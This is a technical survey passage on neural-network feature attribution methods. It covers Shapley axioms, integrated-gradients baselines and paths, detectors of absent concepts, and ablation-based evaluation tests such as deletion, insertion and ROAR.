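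Suppose a method always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and gives each one the rise it causes. The scores are ε² − ε³, ε − ε² and 1 − ε, or practically 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley value averages over all orders and gives each feature about 1/3. The fixed-order method still satisfies all three axioms. Its scores add up correctly, and it can give any missing feature zero. It is consistent because each score is one of the feature's contributions, so the score cannot fall if none of those contributions fall. It violates only symmetry, because interchangeable features get different scores. Lundberg and Lee had left symmetry out because they believed that consistency implied it.

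*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives a similar counterexample with two features and traces the error to a step that swaps them, which is valid only if the method is already symmetric. Adding symmetry back without restriction can make the scores fail to add up to the change in output. Suppose either of two features alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and only the first is present. Missingness requires a score of zero for the second feature, and symmetry then requires zero for the first as well, so the scores add up to 0 instead of 1. The paper's corrected theorem therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present, and the Shapley value is then the only solution.

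The corrected theorem still holds for many choices of h, so it doesn't determine which one represents absence. It also assumes that different lists of markers always produce different inputs, which is false when a black pixel is filled with black.

### The same zero in integrated gradients

IG doesn't mark features as missing, but it multiplies each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, the difference between its input and baseline values. If the two values are equal, the feature's score is zero, however large the gradient. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that this factor also shrinks the scores of features close to the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel at 5% brightness needs an average gradient 20 times as large as a white pixel's to get the same score.

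These forced zeros carry no information about the network. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a digit classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that IG ranked the pixels in almost the same order, with a correlation near 1. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) reply that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black, so with a black baseline those pixels score zero for every network. When they compared only the pixels that differed from the baseline, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the last layer. Most of the remaining correlation also has little to do with the network, because the gradients are multiplied by the same pixel values in the heatmaps from before and after randomisation.

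Because of completeness, IG also gives other pixels whatever credit the baseline-coloured ones would have received. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, pasted black squares onto a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier that detected the squares with 99.8% accuracy. They explained its predictions with Rectified Gradients, which multiplies filtered gradients by pixel values, and every pixel inside the squares scored exactly zero. IG with a black baseline would also give these pixels zero, and would have to attribute any change in output to the surrounding photograph, which was irrelevant by design.

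A medical example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that the problem isn't limited to colours. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar scores zero. If the other features don't affect the risk, the model might predict a risk of 0.95 for both the patient and the baseline, so there is no difference to attribute. The scores leave out the baseline's output, which already reflects the danger. The same can happen with the swallowing disorders that Geiger and colleagues study, where missing pressure may be the sign of disease.

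If the baseline is a normal blood sugar level, the patient's fatal level differs from it and can receive credit for the risk. A level exactly equal to the baseline would receive zero credit, but few doctors would object to that. However, pixels in photographs have no comparable normal value.

### Does zero mean absent or merely unchanged?

Defenders of zero credit say that if x' represents a missing feature, a method shouldn't report that feature as important. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls this "central to the definition of a baseline". Erion and colleagues agree that the baseline is unimportant by definition, but consider this an unfortunate consequence of choosing a baseline arbitrarily.

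The multiplication that produces the zero also has a good justification. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) describes a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000. The gradients alone, 1.05 and 10, show which investment would earn more from another dollar, but not how much each contributed to the total. If the investor had put nothing into the second investment, its contribution would correctly be zero.

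But Ancona and colleagues also point out the weakness in this argument. A baseline has to be an ordinary input, so a real value that happens to equal it looks the same as the placeholder for a missing value. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the black image is a valid input, but Ancona and colleagues say this causes the confusion. They still use a zero baseline, which they call reasonable but arbitrary.

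The two sides agree on the arithmetic, and the defence works when the user wants to compare the photograph with a black image. The beetle's black pixels are the same in both, so they can't explain the difference. The defence works less well when the user wants to know what the classifier relied on, because a black pixel can be part of the beetle, whereas an investment of $0 means that no money was invested. A zero score then shows only that the method made no comparison at that pixel, but readers of the heatmap will probably think the pixel didn't matter.

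In some models, we can avoid confusing a missing feature with a present one that has the same value. Ordinary words don't have all-zero embeddings, so a text network's zero baseline will rarely match a real word. A vision transformer can drop the tokens for missing patches, which distinguishes them from black patches.

### Removing the blind spot

Brocki and Chung drop the multiplication by the pixel value. Their heatmaps then highlight the black squares, and also dark sunglasses that the original method had missed. Doing the same in IG would lose completeness, because the scores would become average slopes instead of amounts of output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, note that a heatmap multiplied by the input would never highlight a black ball on a white background, but that multiplying gives the right contributions in a linear model. They therefore show their heatmaps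 both with and without the multiplication.

*XRAI* keeps the multiplication and runs IG with both a black and a white baseline. The centre of the beetle now gets credit, because every pixel differs from at least one of the two. However, averaging the two results can cancel the credit for mid-grey pixels. In a linear model with weight w, a pixel of brightness x scores wx against black and w(x − 1) against white. The average is w(x − 0.5), which is zero for mid-grey (x = 0.5). Deep networks aren't linear, so the cancellation will usually be only partial.

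Expected gradients goes further by averaging over many baselines from the data. Erion and colleagues recommend it partly because it doesn't force any particular pixel value to be unimportant. A black pixel scores zero only against training pictures that are also black at that position, which is rare in varied photographs but common in MNIST. In a linear model, the score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature now gets zero credit when it equals its average. That is sensible for blood pressure, but for photographs the method compares the input with unrelated pictures, which hardly represent absence.

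A maximum-distance baseline avoids the blind spot entirely, but for a photograph it is a crude negative of the image, which no longer represents absence. All these remedies weaken the link between the baseline and absence to some degree. Averaging is the better compromise when the average is meaningful, as it is in many tabular datasets.

### When the missing thing is the reason

A network can also respond to the absence of something in the picture. For example, an empty centre helps distinguish a handwritten 0 from other digits. Ancona and colleagues found that IG gave high scores to this empty centre for one of their digit classifiers. They had encoded the background as −1 and the strokes as 1, so their zero baseline was mid-grey and the black centre differed from it. With a black baseline, the centre would have scored zero.

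*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) systematically studies neurons that encode the absence of a concept, which it defines as neurons whose activation falls when the concept is added to the input. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept, and another source of activation for that connection to suppress.

In one experiment, a small network learned to tell whether a picture contains a green pixel. Every picture also has 8 to 12 pixels in other colours, so only green separates the classes. The "no green" output learned a positive connection to a channel that detects red and blue, and a negative one to a channel that detects green. For a picture without green, IG with a zero baseline highlighted the red and blue pixels, even though both classes contain them, and could not show that the lack of green mattered.

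A simplified version makes the reason clear. Let the "no green" output be r − g, where r is the amount of red and blue and g the amount of green:

| Input (r, g) | Baseline (r, g) | Score of red and blue | Score of green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No green (1, 0) | Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| With green (1, 1) | Black (0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| No green (1, 0) | Same picture with green (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, green is absent from both the input and the baseline, so it scores zero. Hesse and colleagues propose the comparison in the second row, non-target attribution, which explains the same "no green" output for pictures from the other class. Green is present in those pictures, and its negative score shows that it suppresses the output. The third row gives the lack of green full credit directly, but someone has to suspect green before choosing that baseline. Running IG on varied pictures from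 other classes can reveal a concept that nobody suspected.

Their second proposal is to look for the inputs that activate a neuron least, whereas researchers usually look for those that activate it most. In ImageNet classifiers, neurons that respond to one dog breed were often suppressed by features of similar breeds. Pasting the least activating patches into photographs changed 84% of a ResNet-50's correct predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches also added evidence for other classes. When Hesse and colleagues allowed only suppression, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%, so absence has a measurable but much smaller effect in this test.

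An experiment with skin lesions by Hesse and colleagues shows the practical value more clearly. In the training pictures, every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalises the network for giving the patch a high score when it predicts "benign". The corrected network still used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy, and recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when patches were added to them. Also penalising the patch's score for the "malignant" output raised this to 43%. On pictures without patches, accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, which matched a network trained without the bias.

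The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation with two classes, and more classes require more computation. Negative scores can also be noise, so Hesse and colleagues checked some of them by inserting the concept and measuring whether the output fell. Non-target attribution doesn't remove the blind spot. If a network relied on the absence of a black square, IG with a black baseline would give the square zero attribution even in a picture that contained it.

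## May an explanation use inputs unlike the training data?

Even with a realistic baseline, integrated gradients (IG) can run the classifier on unrealistic inputs. Suppose the input is a brain scan with a tumour and the baseline is a healthy version of the same scan, of the kind that Geiger and colleagues generate. IG runs the classifier on blends of the two in which the tumour is partly transparent, and no scanner produces such images.

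Frye and colleagues describe the data manifold as a thin surface on which a few hidden variables determine all the features. For example, if every picture in a dataset shows one white dot on black, the dot's position determines every pixel. A blend halfway between two such pictures has two grey dots, which no single position can produce.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out that rounding every blended value in a genetic record to a valid genotype may still produce a combination that nobody in the data has. Its method instead builds the path from the genotypes of real people. This is rarely possible with photographs, because few datasets contain a series of real pictures leading from a canary to a particular goldfinch.

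### Where along the path the scores arise

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the output of Inception V4 rises mostly near the baseline, so the blends of baseline and photograph that contribute most to the sum of the scores look least like the photograph. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) shows an image for which the gradients at α = 0.02 alone explain the decision very well, although that blend is 98% baseline.

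However, a part of the path that adds little to the sum of the scores can still contribute much to a heatmap. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path at the point where the output has completed 90% of its rise. For 2,500 ImageNet photographs and the network Inception-v3, this point came at α = 0.28 on average. By completeness, the scores from the flat stretch after it add up to only a tenth of the total. In absolute value, however, they were about 2.5 times as large as the scores from the rise.

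Both results can hold because large positive and negative scores cancel. If one pixel's score rises by 5 on the flat stretch and another's falls by 5, the output doesn't change, but both pixels stand out in a heatmap of absolute values.

The scores from the flat stretch were also worse. Miglani and colleagues removed the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels in turn and measured the gap between the two effects, where a larger gap is better. The gap was 0.284 for scores from the rise, 0.249 for ordinary IG and 0.157 for scores from the flat stretch. The flat stretch contains the blends that most resemble the photograph, so much of the noise in IG's heatmaps comes from the more realistic end of the path. This complicates the usual complaint about unrealistic inputs.

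### Arguments over unrealistic inputs

The objection to unrealistic inputs, familiar from missingness bias, is that training does not control a model's outputs on inputs unlike its training data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever a picture contains many random black pixels. This tendency may distort the explanation of the classifier's output for a photo of a real dog.

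Someone could also deliberately make a model behave oddly on unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that used only sensitive features, such as racial background, on realistic inputs. After researchers changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, the Shapley explanations gave the sensitive features no credit.

The case for unrealistic inputs is that a model has an output for every possible input, and its behaviour outside the data is part of what the user wants explained. Realistic inputs also cannot separate features that always occur together. If two features are equal in every example, only an input in which they differ can show which one the network uses. The same reasoning supports marginal averaging in Shapley methods.

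*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls the question a "subject of ongoing debate". It also notes that critics who reject ablation tests for using unrealistic inputs would have to reject IG for the same reason.

The defence is convincing for a user who wants to know how the model works as a function. But unrealistic inputs far outnumber realistic ones, and the defence gives no reason to choose those on a straight line from a black image over any others.

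The critics' remedy, a path that stays within the data, is also limited, because the scores can still depend on how the model behaves outside the data. In the two-pixel edge detector, (1 − x₁) · x₂, if the two pixel values add up to 1 in every real picture, the straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) stays within the data, and each pixel scores 0.5. Adding the term 10(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the model leaves the outputs along this path unchanged, because the term is zero for every real picture. But it raises both gradients by 10, which changes the scores to −9.5 and 10.5.

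The scores change because a pixel's gradient measures the effect of changing that pixel alone, and such a change immediately moves the image outside the data. Bordt, Upadhyay and Akata (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, show that a network can perform well on new data without its gradients lying along the data manifold. They conclude that some change to the network's design or training is necessary, so a better path alone is not enough.

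### Guided IG

Researchers have nevertheless put much effort into better paths. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues trace part of the noise to places on the straight line where the gradients are large but mostly point away from the direction of travel. Their method, Guided IG, chooses the path as it goes:

1. Compute the gradient at the current picture, starting from the baseline.
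2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph, select the 10% whose gradients are closest to zero.
3. Move those pixels towards their final values and leave the others unchanged.
4. Add each moved pixel's gradient times its movement to its score, and repeat until the picture matches the photograph.

A pixel therefore moves while its gradient is small, so it receives little credit. Because completeness fixes the total credit, most of it goes to the pixels that move last.

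The pictures along this path are patchworks in which the least influential parts of the photograph appear first, and they are no more realistic than IG's blends. Guided IG avoids inputs where the output changes steeply, whether or not those inputs resemble the data. To keep the path from straying too far, Kapishnikov and colleagues can make it pass through anchors, which are points on the straight line.

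The heatmaps were scored on how well they matched human annotations of where the object is, with 1 as a perfect score. For an Inception network on ImageNet, IG scored 0.655 and Guided IG 0.712, both with a black baseline. On 165 retina photographs, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, below IG's 0.833 and even below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector. It scored 0.863 with 20 anchors, which make the path keep returning to the straight line that Guided IG was meant to improve on.

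Another test used closed loops, in which the path starts at a photograph, visits two random points and returns. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that every pixel's correct score is zero, because the scores from each loop cancel those from the same loop in reverse. Guided IG's squared error was between a fifth and just over a quarter of IG's. But a method that gave every pixel a score of zero would have no error on this test, so the test favours any method that keeps scores small.

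Guided IG does not satisfy linearity, because its path depends on the model. Take f = x₁ · x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two gradients start equal and stay equal, so the features move together and each scores 0.5. If we add 0.01x₁ to the model, the gradient for x₁ becomes slightly larger, so x₂ moves first. The output doesn't change during this move, because x₁ is still 0. Then x₁ moves and receives all the credit, so the scores are 1.01 and 0. Linearity would require 0.51 and 0.5. Adding 0.01x₂ instead would give all the credit to x₂.

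Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG preserves symmetry, and in this example it does as long as the features are exactly tied. In a real network, exact ties are rare, and a tiny difference between two features can determine which one gets the credit.

### Local path integration

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, keep the straight line but try to start it closer to the input. They want the whole path to lie where the model behaves as it does at the input, and use this function to show why:

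F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ if both values are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1

At the input (1.5, 1.5), x₁ has three times the effect of x₂. But with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives x₁ a score of 2.5 and x₂ a score of 3.5, because two-thirds of the path lies where x₂ has the larger effect. At (4, 4), the scores are 10 and 6. Yang and colleagues call these results misleading, but they are correct as comparisons with (0, 0), because x₂ contributed more to the first part of the rise in output.

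To find nearby baselines for photographs, Yang and colleagues run the whole training set through the network and group photographs with similar outputs. They divide each group into smaller clusters and keep the photograph nearest the centre of each cluster. For a new photograph, the method finds its group and draws baselines from the central photographs kept there. It then averages the IG scores over them, as expected gradients does with a wider choice of baselines.

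The groups are not very local. Yang and colleagues used nine groups for one network and seven for the other, so with 1,000 classes each group covers more than 100 classes on average. Two pictures with similar outputs can also differ in almost every pixel, and a blend of them still looks like a double exposure. Even when a reference lies in the same region as the input, the scores need not match the model's local weights. In the example above, the reference (3.9, 3) gives x₁ a score of 0.3 and x₂ a score of 1 at the input (4, 4), because x₂ is further from its reference value.

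On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the method did better than expected gradients when the test added the highest-ranked pixels first, scoring 0.487 against 0.443 for the network VGG-16 and 0.547 against 0.526 for ResNet-34. When the test deleted pixels, where a lower score is better, the two methods were nearly equal, scoring 0.175 against 0.180 for VGG-16 and 0.257 against 0.259 for ResNet-34. The plain gradient had the best deletion score for ResNet-34, at 0.175.

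Yang and colleagues say they do not intend to define absence perfectly. They argue that, in a large enough sample, some neighbours will differ considerably from the input at any given pixel. This gives every pixel a chance of credit, but the neighbours are photographs with nothing missing. The scores explain why the output for this photograph differs from the average output for pictures the network treats similarly. They also depend on the training set, which users of a published model often don't have.

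### FRInGe and the uniform prediction

*FRInGe* uses a prediction as its reference instead of an image. This prediction is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes probability 1/C.

The method first computes a route from the model's actual prediction to this reference. It takes the square root of every probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the shortest route between two predictions on that sphere is an arc. Squaring the coordinates of any point on the arc turns them back into probabilities. For a two-class model that is certain of its answer, the route runs from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the halfway point is about (0.85, 0.15).

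The method then searches for pictures that produce these predictions. Starting from the photograph, it repeatedly changes the picture so that the model's prediction moves towards the next point on the route. It limits how much the prediction and the pixels may change in one step, and it penalises changes that are not spatially smooth. It adds up gradients times pixel changes, as IG does, and reverses the signs at the end because the steps lead away from the photograph.

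FRInGe had a higher average than every existing method it was compared with on five of the six ImageNet networks tested. This average measures whether the sizes of the attribution scores match changes in the model's confidence as pixels are added. For ResNet-18, FRInGe's result was 0.597, against 0.443 for IG and 0.577 for Blur IG. Blur IG did better than FRInGe on the standard insertion and deletion tests. FRInGe took between 4.7 and 22.3 times as long as IG with 300 steps, and more than five minutes per picture on ResNet-152.

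The path doesn't always reach its reference. On ResNet-50, even without the limit on pixel changes, the final prediction differed from the uniform one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.4 on average, about the same as a prediction spread evenly over 88 of the 1,000 classes. The limit tends to increase this gap. Completeness holds only relative to the image the path reaches, and numerical error can be large. With the limit in place, the sum of the scores differed from the actual change in output by 42% on average for ResNet-50, compared with 1% for ResNet-18.

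A uniform prediction can also mean either that the input contains no evidence for any class or that its evidence for the classes is balanced. A cat-or-dog classifier may output 50% for each class when a picture is blank or when it contains both animals.

In one *FRInGe* example, the model became much less certain while the picture still looked almost the same. This happened when the method followed the planned predictions in the simplest way, without the smoothness penalties. The result resembles the adversarial microscope that counts as neutral for "elephant". Adding the penalties made the picture change more smoothly and improved results on most measures. But the penalties also remove fine detail, and the paper describes them as an assumption about images that the theory does not require. The definition of absence based only on predictions therefore had to be combined with the older idea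 that absence is destroyed detail.

The penalties and limits also make the scores depend on how the software encodes the pixels, so the method loses IG's independence from units. Each photograph leads to its own final picture, so there is no longer one fixed picture of absence that a user could inspect in advance.

### Does a better path replace a definition of absence?

For a fixed baseline and input, the attributions add up to the same total on every path. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* shows that changing the path can only move credit between features, and only if the model does more than add up a separate effect for each feature. For example, if the model is x₁ · x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature half the credit, while changing x₁ first and then x₂ gives all of it to x₂.

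Many newer methods change the baseline and the path together, as *IG2* (2024) does, so it is hard to tell which change helped. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* tests the effect of the path separately by taking curved paths from two image generators and replacing each with a straight line between the same endpoints. The curved paths had no consistent advantage. With a diffusion model, the straight line did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With the other generator, it did better in 10 and worse in 13.

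The same paper compares older methods with straight lines from random noise, averaged over several datasets and two networks:

| Baseline and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Top pixel on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight line (IG) | 0.264 | 0.277 | 71% |
| Black, Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 82% |
| One noise image, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 81% |
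| One noise image, 16 varied paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 84% |
| 16 noise images, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 85% |

Guided IG points to the object more often than IG does, but replacing the black baseline with noise improves the deletion and insertion results far more than Guided IG does. These tests fill deleted pixels with an average colour, so they favour some definitions of absence over others. The results still suggest that the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of path.

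Choosing a path on principle also raises the question of which baseline to use. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires a path that doesn't depend on the gradients of the model being explained, which rules out Guided IG. It uses the flow that turns noise into photographs with the least total movement. In the ideal case, each photograph's path is a straight line, so the method becomes IG with a noise image matched to the photograph as the baseline. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) keeps its path on a surface of realistic pictures learned by a generator, but that generator cannot reproduce a purely black or white image. Requiring realistic paths therefore means giving up the usual baselines and specifying replacements.

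A better path can reduce noise, but the method still needs a definition of absence, even if that definition is less obvious. In local path integration, the definition is in the grouping of the training pictures, and in FRInGe it is partly in the smoothness penalties. Guided IG keeps the choice of baseline explicit, and the two-pixel edge detector shows how much the scores still depend on it. For this detector, Guided IG's selection rule gives exactly the same scores as IG with the black, white and mid-grey baselines. With black or white, only one pixel differs from the input, so any path that changes only that pixel gives it all the credit.

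## Can tests show which definition is right?

An experiment might settle which baseline represents absence if argument cannot. The usual experiment is the ablation test, which removes the features with the highest attribution scores and measures how far the model's output falls.

Two versions are standard. The deletion test replaces pixels in order of rank and adds up the outputs along the way:

deletion score = Σ f(x with its top k pixels replaced), summed over k = 1, …, d

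A lower score is better. The insertion test starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values, restores the original pixels in order of rank and adds up the outputs in the same way, so a higher score is better.

Both tests must replace the removed pixels with something, so they require a definition of absence before they can evaluate one. That choice matters for the two-pixel edge detector, (1 − x₁) · x₂ at the input (0, 1), because integrated gradients (IG) ranks the right pixel first with a black baseline and the left pixel first with a white one.

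| Fill used by the deletion test | Score of the black-baseline ranking | Score of the white-baseline ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With a black fill, replacing the right pixel brings the output to 0 at once, while replacing the left pixel changes nothing because it is already black. A white fill reverses this. Each ranking gets a perfect score on the test that uses the same definition of absence.

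### Different fills, different winners

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that its network classified correctly. One test replaced the top-ranked pixels with an average colour, and another with blurred values. Baselines of uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training data beat most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test blurred pixels with the same blur width, 20. The article leaves for future work whether uniform noise would do better still if the test filled pixels with uniform noise.

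Removing single pixels also has a practical flaw, because the neighbours of a removed pixel reveal much of its value. The article therefore reports a test that removes a whole box around the heatmap's centre of mass. In this test, all the baselines gave similar results, only slightly better than a heatmap of random noise. The test is a poor way to compare baselines because the object in a photograph and the centre of mass of a random heatmap are both usually near the middle of the image.

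The ranking of baselines does not hold for tabular data. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods on five datasets, including credit card transactions and emails. It replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how much accuracy fell. No baseline was best in every test. Uniform noise, which was among the best baselines on photographs, often did little or no better than a random ranking of features, as did the maximum-distance baseline. Constant values, blurred values, Gaussian noise and averages over the training data generally did well.

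Haug and colleagues suggest that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the data. The good result for constants fits this if the constant was zero, because they had rescaled every continuous feature to average zero. A zero baseline in their study is then an average case, unlike the black image that zero produces for photographs.

In a linear model where feature i has weight wᵢ, replacing its value xᵢ with c lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − c). This is also the feature's IG score with baseline c. The deletion score is lowest when the features that lower the output most are deleted first. For a linear model, a deletion test that replaces deleted features with c therefore always gives IG with baseline c the best possible score.

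Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove this for c = 0 in *Back to the Baseline* and show that a different fill changes which methods score best. With a zero fill, the best methods for a linear model include IG with a zero baseline and the gradient multiplied by the input. If the test instead adds random noise to a feature's original value, the average effect depends only on the feature's weight, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. Their proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises every value, so reversing the gradient's ranking gives the lowest deletion score. Their main point still holds, because the best order no longer depends on the features' own values.

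They also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 11 fills, including noise, constant colours, shuffled patches and images with some spatial frequencies removed. Under the deletion test, the ranking of attribution methods changed greatly with the fill. The insertion test, run on 14,000 explanations, gave steadier rankings.

Picard and colleagues traced the steadiness to a weakness in the insertion test. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike the training data. The test starts from a picture that is all fill, so methods score higher when they restore something the network recognises in fewer steps. Most of the deletion score came from pictures that still resembled photographs.

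### Three baselines and three paths

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score might cancel some of these distortions. Picard and colleagues tried this with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods, and the rankings still depended on the fill.

DiffID, the measure used in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, is based on the same subtraction. Plain IG's score nearly doubled when a blurred baseline replaced the zero image, but the results for two other paths complicate the comparison:

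| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method does best with a different baseline, so the test does not identify one right baseline, even for the same network and photographs. The ranking of the methods also changes. With a zero image, Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as IG. With a blurred copy it leads by only 0.010, and with the average colour it scores below Guided IG. The paper's main experiments use a zero image for IG, which is its worst baseline of the three.

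Spectral IG's scores vary least between baselines, which the paper counts as a strength. Low variation is convenient for users, but it doesn't show that a method's definition of a missing feature is right, because the scores of a method that ignored the baseline would not vary at all.

### Looking for a neutral fill

A fair test would need a fill that removes the evidence without producing a strange picture. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how much the fill lowered the network's class scores, and strangeness by how far the filled picture was from the nearest training picture in the network's internal features. Among the standard fills, those that removed more evidence also produced stranger pictures. When the fill covered the entire picture, the network usually still predicted some class with confidence.

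They also reject generated fills, because a generator replaces the removed region with what its surroundings suggest. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the dog with more snow, which adds to the evidence the test is meant to remove.

Their own solution is to search for a picture that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail found in an average photograph. The resulting picture differs greatly from one network to another. It balanced the two properties better than the standard fills did. However, this is another definition based on the model's internal state, and a test that uses it may well favour baselines of the same kind. The picture is also not quite neutral, because the last layer adds a constant to each class score, and these constants can favour some classes even when the layer's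 inputs are all zero.

### Letting the test choose the baseline

If different baselines score best on different tests, a program can search for the one that scores best on a given test. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) does this with five types of baseline: constant values, blur, uniform noise, Gaussian noise around the original, and training examples. It applies them to the activations in a late layer of the network instead of to the pixels.

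The program chooses a type of baseline, draws one, makes a heatmap and scores it with the chosen test. A good score makes the program more likely to choose that type again for similar photographs. After training on 5,000 photographs, it draws eight baselines for each new photograph and keeps the heatmap with the best score.

The best-scoring type of baseline depended on the test. For a ResNet-101, uniform noise produced the best heatmap for 51% of photographs under the deletion test but only 26% under the insertion test, where Gaussian noise was best most often, at 41%. Training examples were best for only 2% of photographs under deletion, although they had been among the top performers in the earlier comparison on 1,000 photographs.

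BEE beat all the other methods tested on all eight measures. On ResNet-101, for example, its deletion score was 11.2 and IG's was 13.5, where lower is better. This is unsurprising, since BEE used the score to choose from several heatmaps, while each other method was scored on only one. BEE also used the network's activations, which carry more information about objects than pixels do.

BEE largely sets aside the question of what absence means. For the same network and photograph, it can produce one heatmap for the deletion test and another for the insertion test, and it gives no reason to believe either. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on the right measure. Their approach makes sense for someone whose purpose, such as finding a small region that preserves the prediction, matches a particular measure. The measure then determines what the heatmap means, and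 the baseline is only a setting to tune.

### Retraining on damaged pictures

When a model's output falls after pixels disappear, the cause may be lost evidence or the strangeness of the picture. Geiger and colleagues could not separate the two when they limited a heatmap to a doctor's outline. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate them by retraining the network. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

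1. Make a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures. A larger fall means a better heatmap.

They argue that a fill becomes uninformative only after a network has learned to treat it that way. In their experiment, a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered pictures, not from missing information.

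Retraining also changed the result for IG. Removing IG's top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy quickly without retraining, as it should if the ranking is good, but with retraining IG did worse than a random ranking on all three large datasets and at every level of removal. Hooker and colleagues tested IG only with a black baseline and 25 steps, so this result doesn't cover other baselines. Part of the failure may also come from how they ranked the pixels. Squaring the scores, which puts pixels with strongly negative scores near the top along with strongly positive ones, raised IG slightly above random.

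ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a new network. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes two features that carry nearly the same information. The original model uses only the first, so a correct heatmap gives that feature all the credit. After the test removes the first feature, the new model learns to use the second and is just as accurate, which makes the correct heatmap look worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and test several levels of removal, expecting accuracy to fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

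In photographs, neighbouring pixels are close to being copies of one another. A heatmap that marks scattered pixels therefore leaves most of the information in place, even if the original network depends on exactly those pixels. A smooth heatmap removes whole regions, copies included. This may explain some otherwise puzzling results:

- *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy did not fall for IG until 70% of the pixels were gone. Smoothing the heatmaps of the paper's own method improved its result to the level of smoother rivals.
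- *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps.

ROAR can also rank baselines differently from other tests. In Shih and colleagues' retraining test, generated counterfactuals and the nearest training examples from the rival class beat expected gradients. But in their two tests that change one pixel at a time, expected gradients beat the generated counterfactuals.

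### ROAD and the shape of the hole

Retraining creates another problem when the fill is a single colour. Suppose a heatmap marks exactly the pixels that show a goldfinch. Replacing those pixels with the fill colour leaves a flat patch in the shape of the bird, and a new network trained on such images can learn to recognise the goldfinch from its outline. Accuracy then stays high, so the heatmap scores poorly even though it marked the right pixels.

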